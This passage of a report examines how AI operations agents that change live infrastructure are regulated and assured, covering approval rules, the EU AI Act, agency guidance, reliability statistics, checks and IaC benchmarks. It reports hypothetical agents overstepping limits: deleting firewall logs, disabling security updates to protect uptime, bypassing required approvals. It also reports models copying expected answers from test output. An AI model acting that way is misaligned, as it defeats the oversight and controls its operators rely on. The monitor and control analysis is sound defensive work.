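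These plans come closest to setting an error rate, because they contain acceptance criteria. Suppose a company sells software that finds strokes on brain scans and plans to retrain it every year. It might promise to release a new version only if that version misses at most 5% of the strokes in a fixed test set. That limit would apply only to the errors of that one device, so an agent that released the new version would have no error rate of its own to meet.

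The FDA asks manufacturers to state whether people or software will implement each modification, so a plan can include automatic updates. An agent could implement a modification listed in the plan, but the plan would not cover unforeseen repairs, which are much of what companies want operations agents for. If the agent were part of the manufacturer's production or quality system, the manufacturer would also have to validate it for its intended use.

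### Whether an agent may approve a change

Separation of duties means that the person who makes a change cannot also approve it. Under the EU finance rules, this almost certainly rules out an agent that approves its own change. The European Commission says the separation is meant to keep the evaluation objective and prevent conflicts of interest. An agent's review of its own change would not be objective if it missed the same problems it missed when making the change, even if the agent has no bonus or reputation to protect. The regulation also bars banks from granting combinations of access rights that someone could use to bypass controls, and an account that can both write and approve changes has such a combination.

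The other rules are looser. Neither CIP-010-4 nor Regulation SCI explicitly requires a separate approver. The simplified rules for some smaller EU financial firms, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, require approval without mentioning independence. A utility whose written procedures let an agent authorise its own changes might therefore comply with the wording of CIP-010-4, but it would have trouble convincing an auditor that anyone had authorised them.

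It is less clear whether the independent approver must be a person. The EU regulation requires independence between "functions" and does not require a person to approve each change. Its rules on identity mention both natural persons and systems, so it could have specified a person here too. The Act itself requires appropriate lines of management to approve the change process. A reasonable reading is that people must approve the procedure and software may apply it to individual changes.

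A deterministic check fits this reading well. Suppose the bank's database team writes a rule that the number of copies times the connections per copy must stay below 900, and only that team can edit the rule. If an agent proposes 60 connections for each of 20 copies, the check refuses the change because the total would be 1,200, but it would allow 44 connections per copy, which total 880. The database team has in effect approved every change that passes the check in advance, much as the FDA does with a change control plan, and an auditor can read the rule.

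But the team has approved only what the rule covers. If the same edit also shortens a timeout, nobody has approved the new timeout, so the release system should send any edit that changes another setting to a person. The bank would still have to test the change and record its purpose and fall-back procedure, even if the multiplication is correct.

A second agent could judge changes for which nobody has written a rule, which makes it more useful than a fixed check. It is also harder to accept as an approver, because nobody can know in advance what it will approve. A bank could make the two functions organisationally independent by putting the approving agent under its risk department, with separate instructions, a separate account and a model from another provider. If both agents ran on the same model and one team maintained their instructions, little except their account names would separate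 them. Yet none of these rules contains a test for errors that two approvers share, whether they are people or copies of one model.

Agents may also rely too readily on each other's outputs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) and partner agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent whose outputs other agents come to rely on. An attacker who compromises one minor tool can then use the purchasing agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. A bank would be exposed in the same way if the agent approving a change read only a summary from the agent proposing it. The approving agent should at least read the edited files and test results itself.

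Banks have a strong incentive to automate approval. A team that handles 200 changes a month approves about nine each working day, and at four times that volume it would approve 36. Under the rules' current wording, the safest way to reduce the number that people approve is to let fixed checks approve narrow, common types of change and have people approve the rest. A second agent could review the remaining changes before a person does, which all of these rules allow.

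### When an operations agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems themselves. One of its high-risk categories covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The obligations for this category were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

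The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the category narrowly. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, all three of these conditions must hold: the AI is intended as a safety component, it is for managing or operating one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and a government has designated the organisation using it as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one cloud provider but not at a smaller competitor that has not been designated.

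A safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. An agent that repairs a cloud provider's network or database service would normally fall outside the category, even if its mistakes could cut off thousands of companies. In its draft examples, the European Commission excludes AI that manages trouble tickets, predicts network load or optimises the network, but includes AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. AI used only for cyber security also falls outside the category, so an agent that only installs security patches would be exempt.

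An agent that changes the fire alarm controller's settings is harder to classify. It does not detect fires, but McCann FitzGerald notes that the draft also counts controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function. If the agent can switch off a detector or change the temperature that triggers it, the agent probably belongs in the category. A provider could avoid the question by giving its operations agent no access to the building's safety systems.

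The Commission's electricity examples are difficult to apply. It treats a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown, but not if it detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check. It also excludes a system that warns a control centre of likely outages, partly because the system does not act by itself and a false warning causes no outage. An agent that switched loads on its own could not be excluded for those reasons.

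The emphasis on direct protection may also leave it unclear whether some systems that can fail dangerously count as high-risk. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, another law firm's commentary, notes that the consequences of a malfunction can be enough to make a system a safety component. On that view, an agent that optimises water pumps to save energy could be high-risk if a bad setting would endanger people. The draft's exclusion of optimisation systems suggests that it would not be.

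If an agent is high-risk, its provider must design it for human oversight and automatic logging. The organisation using it must keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the agent. The provider must also declare how accurate the agent is. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, so a grid operator could not tell from the provider's figure whether the agent was accurate enough.

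Systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's model would count as a significant change. Companies that replace their models every few months would need an answer well before the deadline.

### Official guidance on agents

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives the most specific advice for industrial equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published it in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and power lines. The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing law.

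The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. If an AI only makes recommendations, the operator can handle them through its existing change management process. An agent at a water company could propose a new pump schedule, which an engineer would review like any other change.

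CISA and its partners also prefer that operators send data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no standing connection into the network. That would prevent an agent from logging in to repair a controller. Operators who do let AI act should set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control, but the agencies do not supply those thresholds. They ask operators to know how often the AI raises false alarms and misses real faults, and to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones. The comparison matters when faults are rare. If a system catches the only two real faults in a year but raises a false alarm every week, about 96% of its alarms are false.

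Later guidance, issued in May 2026 by ASD's ACSC and its partners, covers agents more broadly. It advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Taken literally, this rules out most repairs to a bank's live payment service.

Two of its examples concern operations work directly. In one, an agent has broad write access so that it can install security patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. In the other, an agent whose goal is to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. A company would risk the second failure if it gave an agent an availability target and no other constraints.

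The agencies expect the limits to loosen with experience. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) describes their advice to increase autonomy gradually and keep human oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions. In July 2026, ASD (2026) likewise recommended starting with lower-risk uses. The guidance doesn't specify what evidence would justify the next step. For example, if a bank had run an agent on minor services for a year, the guidance gives no figure for how few failures would justify giving the agent access to payments.

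US agencies have since published advice on what to do when an agent exceeds its authority, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An agent that bypassed a required approval to restore a service sooner could fit this definition even if the repair worked. The agencies advise organisations to preserve the evidence, shut the activity down and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work. A bank that followed this advice would need enough engineers to run the service without the agent until then.

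### Who is responsible for an agent's change

Regulators hold companies and people responsible, and nothing in these rules lets a company pass that responsibility to an agent. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a firm's management body is ultimately responsible for technology risk, and the firm stays fully responsible when it uses an outside supplier. A bank that rents an agent from a model provider therefore answers to its supervisor for what the agent does. CIP-010-4 places its duties on the utility. For industrial equipment, CISA and its partners state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety.

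Individual managers can be liable too. In 2023 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer platform in 2018. A supplier built and ran the platform, but the regulator found that Abarca had not made sure that TSB got adequate assurance of the supplier's readiness. A manager who relied on a vendor's benchmark scores when letting an agent change live systems could face a similar complaint.

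Under Regulation SCI, staff are not liable for helping an exchange break the rule on systems compliance if they reasonably carried out their duties under its written policies and had no reasonable cause to believe that the policies were failing. An exchange that used an agent would need to write down who supervises it, who can stop it and who reads its logs, because otherwise its staff could not show that they had carried out their duties.

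According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the May 2026 guidance warns that agentic systems can obscure the cause of an action and leave an organisation unsure who is liable for it. Suppose an engineer at a bank writes a vague instruction, an agent misreads it, a second agent approves the result, and the change causes an outage in the same week that the provider updated the model. The bank still has to answer to its supervisor and its customers, but it may not be able to show whose mistake caused the outage.

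The sector rules mostly leave it to contracts whether a firm can recover the loss from the provider. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product. They let people claim for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but they do not cover a bank's lost revenue. A bank would have to negotiate that protection before giving the agent access.

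## How much testing would prove a failure rate, and what checks around the agent can add

Regulators rarely set a maximum failure rate for changes, so a company usually has to choose its own limit and show that its agent stays within it. The most direct evidence is a long run of changes without a failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent causes a failure in a share p of its changes, and the outcome of one change does not affect the next. The probability of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time, so the highest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is approximately e⁻ᵖⁿ, which gives pn ≈ 2.996. After n changes without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

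After 3,000 changes without a failure, a company can claim with 95% confidence that its agent fails less than once in 1,000 changes. At 200 changes a month, this takes 15 months. One failure raises the number of changes needed to about 4,700, and a second raises it to 6,300.

An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 changes still has a 5% chance of making 3,000 changes without a failure. If a vendor tested 20 versions with that failure rate on 3,000 changes each and kept any that had no failures, it would have a 64% chance of keeping at least one. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence if the vendor does not disclose how many other versions it tried.

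The rule also works for hours of operation. Demonstrating a limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the least strict in IEC 61508, takes 300,000 hours without such a failure, or 34 years. The aviation target of 10⁻⁹ takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, although another part of the standard acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

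### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

Two papers from 1993 made this argument for software in general. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

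The two NASA researchers also examined whether engineers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take hundreds of thousands of years.

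They allowed one exception, which matters for agents. Feasible testing can demonstrate very low failure rates per hour for a system that receives few inputs, if testers can run each input quickly. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. An agent that carries out rollouts also receives few inputs. If a simulated rollout takes ten minutes and a company runs 100 simulations at once, it can complete 3,000 in five hours. An agent that takes one action an hour, with a target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous actions an hour, would need 30 million clean simulations, which 1,000 simulators could finish in about seven months.

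It is then hard to know whether the simulations are right. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that fast, cheap computers have made very long tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerns the test equipment and the oracle, which decides whether a result is correct. If the oracle misses half of an agent's failures, 3,000 apparently clean rollouts support an upper limit on the failure rate of only one in 500.

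*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also considered redundancy and good engineering practice as evidence. Combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that these would still often fall several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. A society that wants such a system must then use it with limited confidence, do without it or openly accept a less strict requirement. Other writers often credit them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. In 2011 they denied having set one, since the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone can afford.

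Under both arguments, a payment company can still test for one failure in 1,000 changes, but a few months without a failure would not prove that an agent is safe enough for a safety function.

### Replies and Bayesian methods

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) replies that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, even if they can't in every case. Where they can, a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

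Bishop (2013) argues in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that software can be less reliable than the target suggests, because other safeguards prevent most accidents and engineers fix faults once they appear. In an avionics example, software with one dangerous fault fails once in 10,000 hours, one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident, and engineers have a one-in-ten chance of fixing the fault after each failure. If each fix takes three months, the accident rate averages about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour over the fleet's life, compared with 10⁻⁷ without fixes.

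Early users would bear more of the risk, and Bishop acknowledges that regulators do not currently accept this kind of argument. The argument also depends on fixes introducing no new faults. That is a fair approximation for a short rule in a deterministic check, but retraining a language model or rewriting its instructions can change its behaviour in unrelated tasks.

Other replies use Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior (how probable each failure rate seemed before testing) and updates it with the results. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives an example from self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than the average US driver, a company needs 275 million miles without a death, in line with the rule of three. If the company was 90% confident before testing that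 the car was 100 times safer than the average driver, it needs only 69 million.

The weakness of the Bayesian approach is that someone has to justify the prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain limit, and then calculates with the least favourable prior that fits them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many clean runs would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also succeed. A prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely requires 4,602, while a conservative version requires 46,861, about ten times as many. Under some conservative priors, no amount of later success makes up for a single failure.

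A small doubt about the prior can also limit how low a failure rate an assessor can justify. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the example of an assessor who is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, but thinks it could fail once in 1,000 if the safety analysis is wrong. The probability of failure on the next use may then be as high as 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁵. Almost all of this comes from the 1% doubt, so lowering the claimed rate further would make no practical difference.

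For agents, the most useful result of this work is probably a way to expand their use in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that a new aircraft type can enter service with enough evidence for the first six months of a small fleet, rather than for its whole working life. Those months then provide evidence for the next six. A bank could similarly ask whether an agent is likely to work on minor services for the next month without a failure. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, 3,000 changes without a failure give a 91% probability that the next 300 will also have none. A calculation like this could supply the figures that official guidance on expanding an agent's autonomy leaves out.

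### Why an agent's record may not apply to its next change

The rule of three assumes that the agent, its work and the live system all stay the same. If a provider replaces the model every three months and the company starts counting again each time, an agent that makes 200 changes a month never accumulates more than 600. Even with no failures, the company could never claim a failure rate below 0.5%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) advises documenting every change to a model, prompt, policy or tool and retesting whatever it affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid.

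Discarding the old record completely may be too strict. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. If there is 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The car's software stays the same, and they leave updates to future work. A company would find it harder to justify 90% confidence that a new language model is at least as good as the old one at every task.

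The live system changes even if the agent does not. Raising the payment service's connection limit to 48 per copy is safe with 20 copies, which need 960 of the database's 1,000 connections. If the company later runs 25 copies, the same edit causes an outage because the copies need 1,200 connections.

Tests may also contain a different mix of tasks from the agent's real work. Suppose an agent fails in one database migration out of 20 and never in anything else. If migrations make up 1% of the tests but 10% of its real work, its failure rate is 0.05% in testing and 0.5% in use. A company can correct for this if it knows the real mix, but not for a kind of task that nobody included in the tests.

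Failures also tend to come in groups, since an agent that misreads an instruction may repeat the mistake in 50 files. This can greatly affect the statistics. Pan and colleagues analysed two years of self-driving tests in California, counting how often cars left autonomous mode. Waymo's cars seemed to improve slightly, but once the analysis allowed for more variation than independent events would show, the trend was indistinguishable from zero. Correlation affects conservative estimates less predictably. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that observing no failures can sometimes justify less confidence in a system than observing a few, possibly because a long run without failures may mean the tests kept repeating the same easy case.

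### From an error budget to a failure rate per rollout

An online service needs far less evidence than an aircraft. Suppose the payment company now makes 1,500 rollouts a month, has a 99.99% availability target, and loses ten minutes of full service whenever a rollout goes wrong. Its error budget is 4.32 minutes a month, so the share of bad rollouts it can tolerate is 4.32 ÷ (1,500 × 10), or about 0.03%.

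This is an average of 0.43 bad rollouts a month. But one bad rollout uses ten minutes, more than the month's whole budget, so the company would miss its target in about 35% of months. For the company to miss it only once a year on average, no more than one rollout in about 17,000 could go wrong. The calculation also leaves no budget for broken hardware or suppliers' outages.

If a canary release confines the harm to 1% of users, a bad rollout is equivalent to only six seconds of full outage. The company can then tolerate 100 times as many bad rollouts, or about 3% of the total instead of 0.03%. Demonstrating that the agent's failure rate is at most 3% takes about 100 clean rollouts, or two days, compared with about 10,400, or seven months, for 0.03%.

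The 3% figure assumes that the canary reveals every bad rollout. If it misses one, the release affects all users for the full ten minutes.

| Bad rollouts the canary misses | Average cost of a bad rollout | Tolerable share of bad rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 minutes | 2.9% |
| 1% | 0.2 minutes | 1.4% |
| 10% | 1.1 minutes | 0.26% |
| 50% | 5.1 minutes | 0.06% |
| All | 10 minutes | 0.03% |

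If the canary misses even one bad rollout in 100, the tolerable rate halves. To show that it misses no more than that, the company would have to release about 300 deliberately faulty versions, and the canary would have to catch them all. The faults would also have to resemble the ones the agent causes.

A release system can catch a bad rollout only if it measures something that the fault changes and the fault appears while few users are exposed. It would miss the connection limit of 60 and a double charge recorded as two successful payments. The harm must also be limited to the canary's users. A canary that corrupts a shared database can harm other users even if the release system stops it within ten minutes.

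A small canary also receives little traffic. If the payment service handles 100 requests a second, a 1% canary handles 600 in ten minutes. By the rule of three, 600 successful requests rule out only failure rates above 0.5%. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 exceeds the target rate tenfold, but more than half of such canaries would show no errors. Ruling out rates above 0.01% takes 30,000 successful requests, or more than eight hours. At 50 rollouts a day, about 17 canaries would then be running at once, and engineers would struggle to tell which one had caused an error.

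### A simple check in front of an untrusted agent

A canary release detects harm after it has begun, but some actions are too dangerous to try even on 1% of users. For these, control engineers use run-time assurance, in which a simpler, trusted backup controller takes over before the equipment leaves its safe limits. The Simplex architecture is one example. Egawa and Mariani describe the same arrangement for AI.

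*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a version for self-driving cars with a doer, a checker and a fallback. The doer proposes a movement, the checker allows it or intervenes, and the fallback puts the car in a state of minimal risk. For the payment service, the agent would be the doer, a deterministic check would be the checker, and the fallback would be to leave the configuration unchanged and page an engineer.

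Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were "an untrusted service account". Every action that affects other systems should pass through a check that the agent can neither disable nor alter. An instruction to respect the connection limit is not such a check, because the agent may ignore it.

An agent can be quite unreliable if the check on its actions is extremely good. Suppose an agent proposes one action an hour, 1% of its actions are dangerous, and the company can accept 10⁻⁷ dangerous events an hour. The agent proposes 0.01 dangerous actions an hour, so the check can let through at most 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.01 of them, or one in 100,000.

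By the rule of three, the check must block 300,000 dangerous actions without missing one. If the company waits for the agent to propose them, at a rate of one every 100 hours, this would take 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. That is as long as the agent would have to run without a failure if there were no check.

Engineers can test a simple check quickly and separately from the agent. At 1,000 made-up dangerous actions a second, testing 300,000 takes five minutes. If the rule is very simple, they can test every case. For example, a rule might require the number of copies times the connections per copy to stay below 900. If the company never runs more than 100 copies or allows more than 500 connections each, there are only 50,000 combinations to test. Nobody can test every case for a language model that reads logs and writes free text.

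Testing every combination proves that the program follows the rule, but not that 900 is the right limit or that every change passes through the check. The doubt Bishop and colleagues describe applies here too. Suppose a company is 99% sure that its check is perfect, and thinks the check could miss one dangerous action in ten if it isn't. The probability of a miss could then be one in 1,000, which is 100 times too high, so the company would need to be 99.99% sure.

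A test of the check must count misses separately from false alarms, since a check that blocked everything would never miss a dangerous action. If a check wrongly refused 5% of 1,500 rollouts a month, engineers would have to review 75 harmless changes and might start overriding it by habit. Salako and Muhammad show that logs which record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to be cautious. In one of their hypothetical logs, a checker makes 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two misses, an overall error rate of 0.008%. If only 100 of the situations were dangerous, the checker missed 2% of them.

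Blocked actions are also hard to score, because nobody sees what would have happened if they had gone ahead. Salako and Muhammad suggest reconstructing the outcome from records made before the intervention. A company could do this by replaying the change on a copy of the live system, although the copy may not behave exactly like the original.

### Errors that the agent and its check share

Multiplying the agent's error rate by the check's miss rate gives the rate of undetected errors only if the miss rate was measured on the agent's own mistakes. Bishop and colleagues warn that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness independently of the vehicle it watches. A check that catches 99.999% of randomly generated bad settings may catch a far smaller share of an agent's errors, which often look plausible.

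Butler and Finelli showed that the reliability of three programs voting on each result depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. Suppose each program runs once a second and fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, two programs fail together about once in 100 million hours. If they are not, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Testing cannot easily show whether failures are independent, because joint failures that happen once in ten million hours would probably not appear in a century of tests. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together much more often than independence predicted. Bishop puts the benefit of independently written versions at no more than a hundredfold.

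Two agents built on the same model have more in common than two programming teams. Pan and colleagues report that such agents often fail together, so companies should not multiply the agents' failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

Hardware engineers estimate shared failures with a β-factor, the share of a component's failures that also affect its duplicates at the same time. If two duplicates each fail 1% of the time and β is 10%, both fail about once in 1,000 times, instead of once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. The draft of part 6 of IEC 61508 includes the method, but only for hardware failures. A company would have to measure an equivalent for its agents by giving them the same tasks and counting how often they fail together.

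A strong argument for a deterministic check is that it does not reason the way the model does, but it may rely on the same wrong data. Suppose the agent and the check both read the number of copies from an outdated inventory that lists 15, when 20 are running. The agent proposes 59 connections per copy. The check calculates a total of 885 and allows it, but the running copies need 1,180. To avoid this, the check should count the running copies itself.

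### Harms that no rule covers and actions that nobody can undo

A check can block only what the people who wrote it thought of. If its rules cover 99% of the dangerous actions an agent might take and never fail on those, the check still misses 1%, which is 1,000 times the limit in the earlier example. Fast testing does not reveal the gap if the same people wrote the tests and the rules. Bishop similarly points out that tests based on a wrong specification leave out the same features of the real world that the specification does.

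A company can reduce this problem by listing the actions that an agent may take and refusing everything else. Unforeseen actions then go to an engineer, but more actions are refused. Permitted actions can still do harm in combination. For example, an agent allowed to shorten how long backups are kept and to delete old data could destroy the only remaining copy by doing both. Pan and colleagues therefore suggest adding a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions. Such a monitor is more complex than a fixed rule, so its reliability is harder to establish.

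The error-budget calculation measures harm by how long an outage lasts, so it does not work for irreversible actions. If a company with a million customers runs a faulty canary on 1% of them, it may charge 10,000 people twice before the release system stops the canary. Nobody can make a leaked password secret again. The check has to stop irreversible actions before they happen, or the company has to make them reversible, for example by keeping deleted data for 30 days.

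Rollbacks can also fail, because a new version may have changed the format of stored data so that the old version cannot read it. Suppose the canary catches every bad rollout, but one rollback in 20 fails and causes a two-hour outage for everyone. A bad rollout then causes about six minutes of downtime on average instead of 0.1, and the tolerable share drops from 2.9% to 0.05%, almost as low as with no canary. To keep half of the canary's benefit, the company could let no more than one rollback in 1,200 fail this way. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 3,600 rehearsals without a failure.

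## Experiments on writing deployment configuration and carrying out deployments

To use these calculations, a company needs to know how often an agent makes mistakes. Researchers have mostly measured this for writing configuration files, the job that requires the least trust. A few have let agents build software or deploy a system. Published success rates range from 0% to over 90%, partly because the studies used different models and checked different things.

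### Five tests for a configuration file

Suppose an engineer at the payment company asks an agent for a PostgreSQL database on Amazon's cloud, AWS, with 30 days of backups. The agent writes this Terraform file:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "payments" {
  engine                      = "postgres"
  instance_class              = "db.t3.medium"
  allocated_storage           = 100
  username                    = "payments"
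  manage_master_user_password = true
  backup_retention_period     = 7
  publicly_accessible         = true
  skip_final_snapshot         = true
}
```

Terraform accepts the file and AWS creates a working database. But AWS will keep backups for only seven days, the database has a public internet address, and its storage is unencrypted because the file does not enable encryption. The file passes the first three tests in this table and fails the last two.

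| Test | Who or what checks it | A fault that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| The file is valid | Terraform reads the file | A setting that does not exist, such as `backup_retention_days` |
| Terraform accepts the plan | Terraform works out what it would create, change or delete | A variable with no value |
| The file deploys | AWS carries out the plan | A machine type that AWS does not offer in that region |
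| The result is what the engineer asked for | A person, or rules written for this request | Seven days of backups instead of 30 |
| The result is secure | A scanner with a general list of rules | A public address, unencrypted storage |

The first three tests need only Terraform and a cloud account. The fourth requires someone to write down what the engineer wanted in a form that software can check, so fewer studies include it.

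### Getting a file to deploy

In 2024 Kon and colleagues published IaC-Eval, a set of 458 tasks in which a model writes Terraform for AWS from a short description. Terraform checks the plan, and rules written for each task check whether it matches the request. GPT-4 solved 19.36% of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 86.6% of a set of Python tasks, according to *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026). That score is now out of date, and it was never very precise. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, found that Terraform accepted the plan for only 59% of IaC-Eval's own reference scripts. They also had to correct the rules for 117 of the 458 tasks, some of which rejected valid alternatives, so a model could lose marks for a correct file.

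After repairing the benchmark, Nekrasov and colleagues ran GPT-4o on every task, using an emulator in place of AWS. Terraform accepted 170 of the 458 files (37%). The rejected files contained 774 errors, and 94.5% of these broke the rules on which resources and settings exist and which are compulsory. In 326 cases GPT-4o used a setting that was not allowed. According to the change log, about 95% of those settings had never existed, so GPT-4o had mostly made up plausible names rather than learned them from old documentation. These errors waste time but do little harm, because Terraform rejects them before anything changes.

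Models can also correct many errors if they see the error messages. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes IaCGen, a system that returns errors to models writing CloudFormation, Amazon's configuration language. IaCGen checks a file's format, then its settings, and then deploys it in an AWS test account. If a step fails, IaCGen first reports only which step failed, and after two failures it passes on the full error message. On 153 tasks, six models deployed between 21% and 30% of their files at the first attempt. Within 15 attempts, Claude 3.5 reached 95.5% and GPT-4o reached 55.2%.

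The paper also reports a 98% success rate for the Claude models, but that figure includes successes that came after hints from a cloud engineer who could consult the correct file. One hint gave the exact network address range to add. The 95.5% figure is better evidence of what a model can do alone.

IaCGen depends on failed deployments doing little harm. The researchers deleted everything after each test, so a bad attempt only wasted time. Zhang and colleagues chose CloudFormation partly because a failed Terraform deployment can leave some resources half created, and somebody then has to clear them up by hand. A company that wanted an agent to learn from deployment errors would need a test account that closely resembled the live one.

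The most common error in IaCGen was a parameter without a value, such as the name of an existing network. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) found the same with newer models. Missing values caused 346 of 413 failed plans. Both studies count a missing value as a failure, but a blank is sometimes the right answer because the model cannot determine which network the company uses. Requiring a model to fill every blank may make it guess, and some models in IaCGen did supply default values that did not exist. In production, a guess that matched the wrong network would be worse than a blank.

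Most configuration work is editing existing files. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 edits to projects that use the AWS Cloud Development Kit, which lets engineers describe infrastructure in an ordinary programming language. Each task supplies about ten files of existing code and an instruction, and unit tests check the resulting template without deploying it. The paper came out in June 2026, but its models date from spring 2025 or earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the first attempt, with 34%. It reached 64% on the second attempt, after seeing the full test output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 65% when it could also look up AWS documentation.

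Tarasova and colleagues warn that these second scores may be too optimistic. The test output often contains the expected value, so a model can copy the answer without understanding the fault. In real work, an agent gets an error message from AWS, which rarely shows what the engineer intended.

### Files that deploy and build the wrong thing

Terraform accepted 170 of GPT-4o's files, but 46 of them (27%) did not do what the request asked. One request was for "a serverless MSK cluster with 3 broker nodes". MSK is Amazon's service for passing messages between programs, and broker nodes are the machines that run it. The request was contradictory, because Amazon, not the customer, chooses the number of brokers in a serverless cluster. GPT-4o wrote a valid file for an ordinary cluster, which the customer has to size and manage. A careful engineer would have asked whether the customer wanted a serverless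 cluster or an ordinary one with three brokers.

Nekrasov and colleagues then gave GPT-4o access to Terraform's documentation, organised as a graph of resources and their settings. Terraform accepted 75.3% of the resulting files, and overall success rose from 27.1% to a little over 60% (the paper gives both 60.4% and 62.6%). However, the remaining errors were harder to detect. Terraform caught only about 64% of the bad files, down from about 86%. For every 100 requests, it accepted between 13 and 15 files that did not do what the request intended, up from 10.

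Better models will probably make fewer of the errors that tools find easily, so a company's checks are likely to stop a smaller share of the bad changes that agents make. A company that uses this share to estimate its change failure rate would have to measure it again with each new model.

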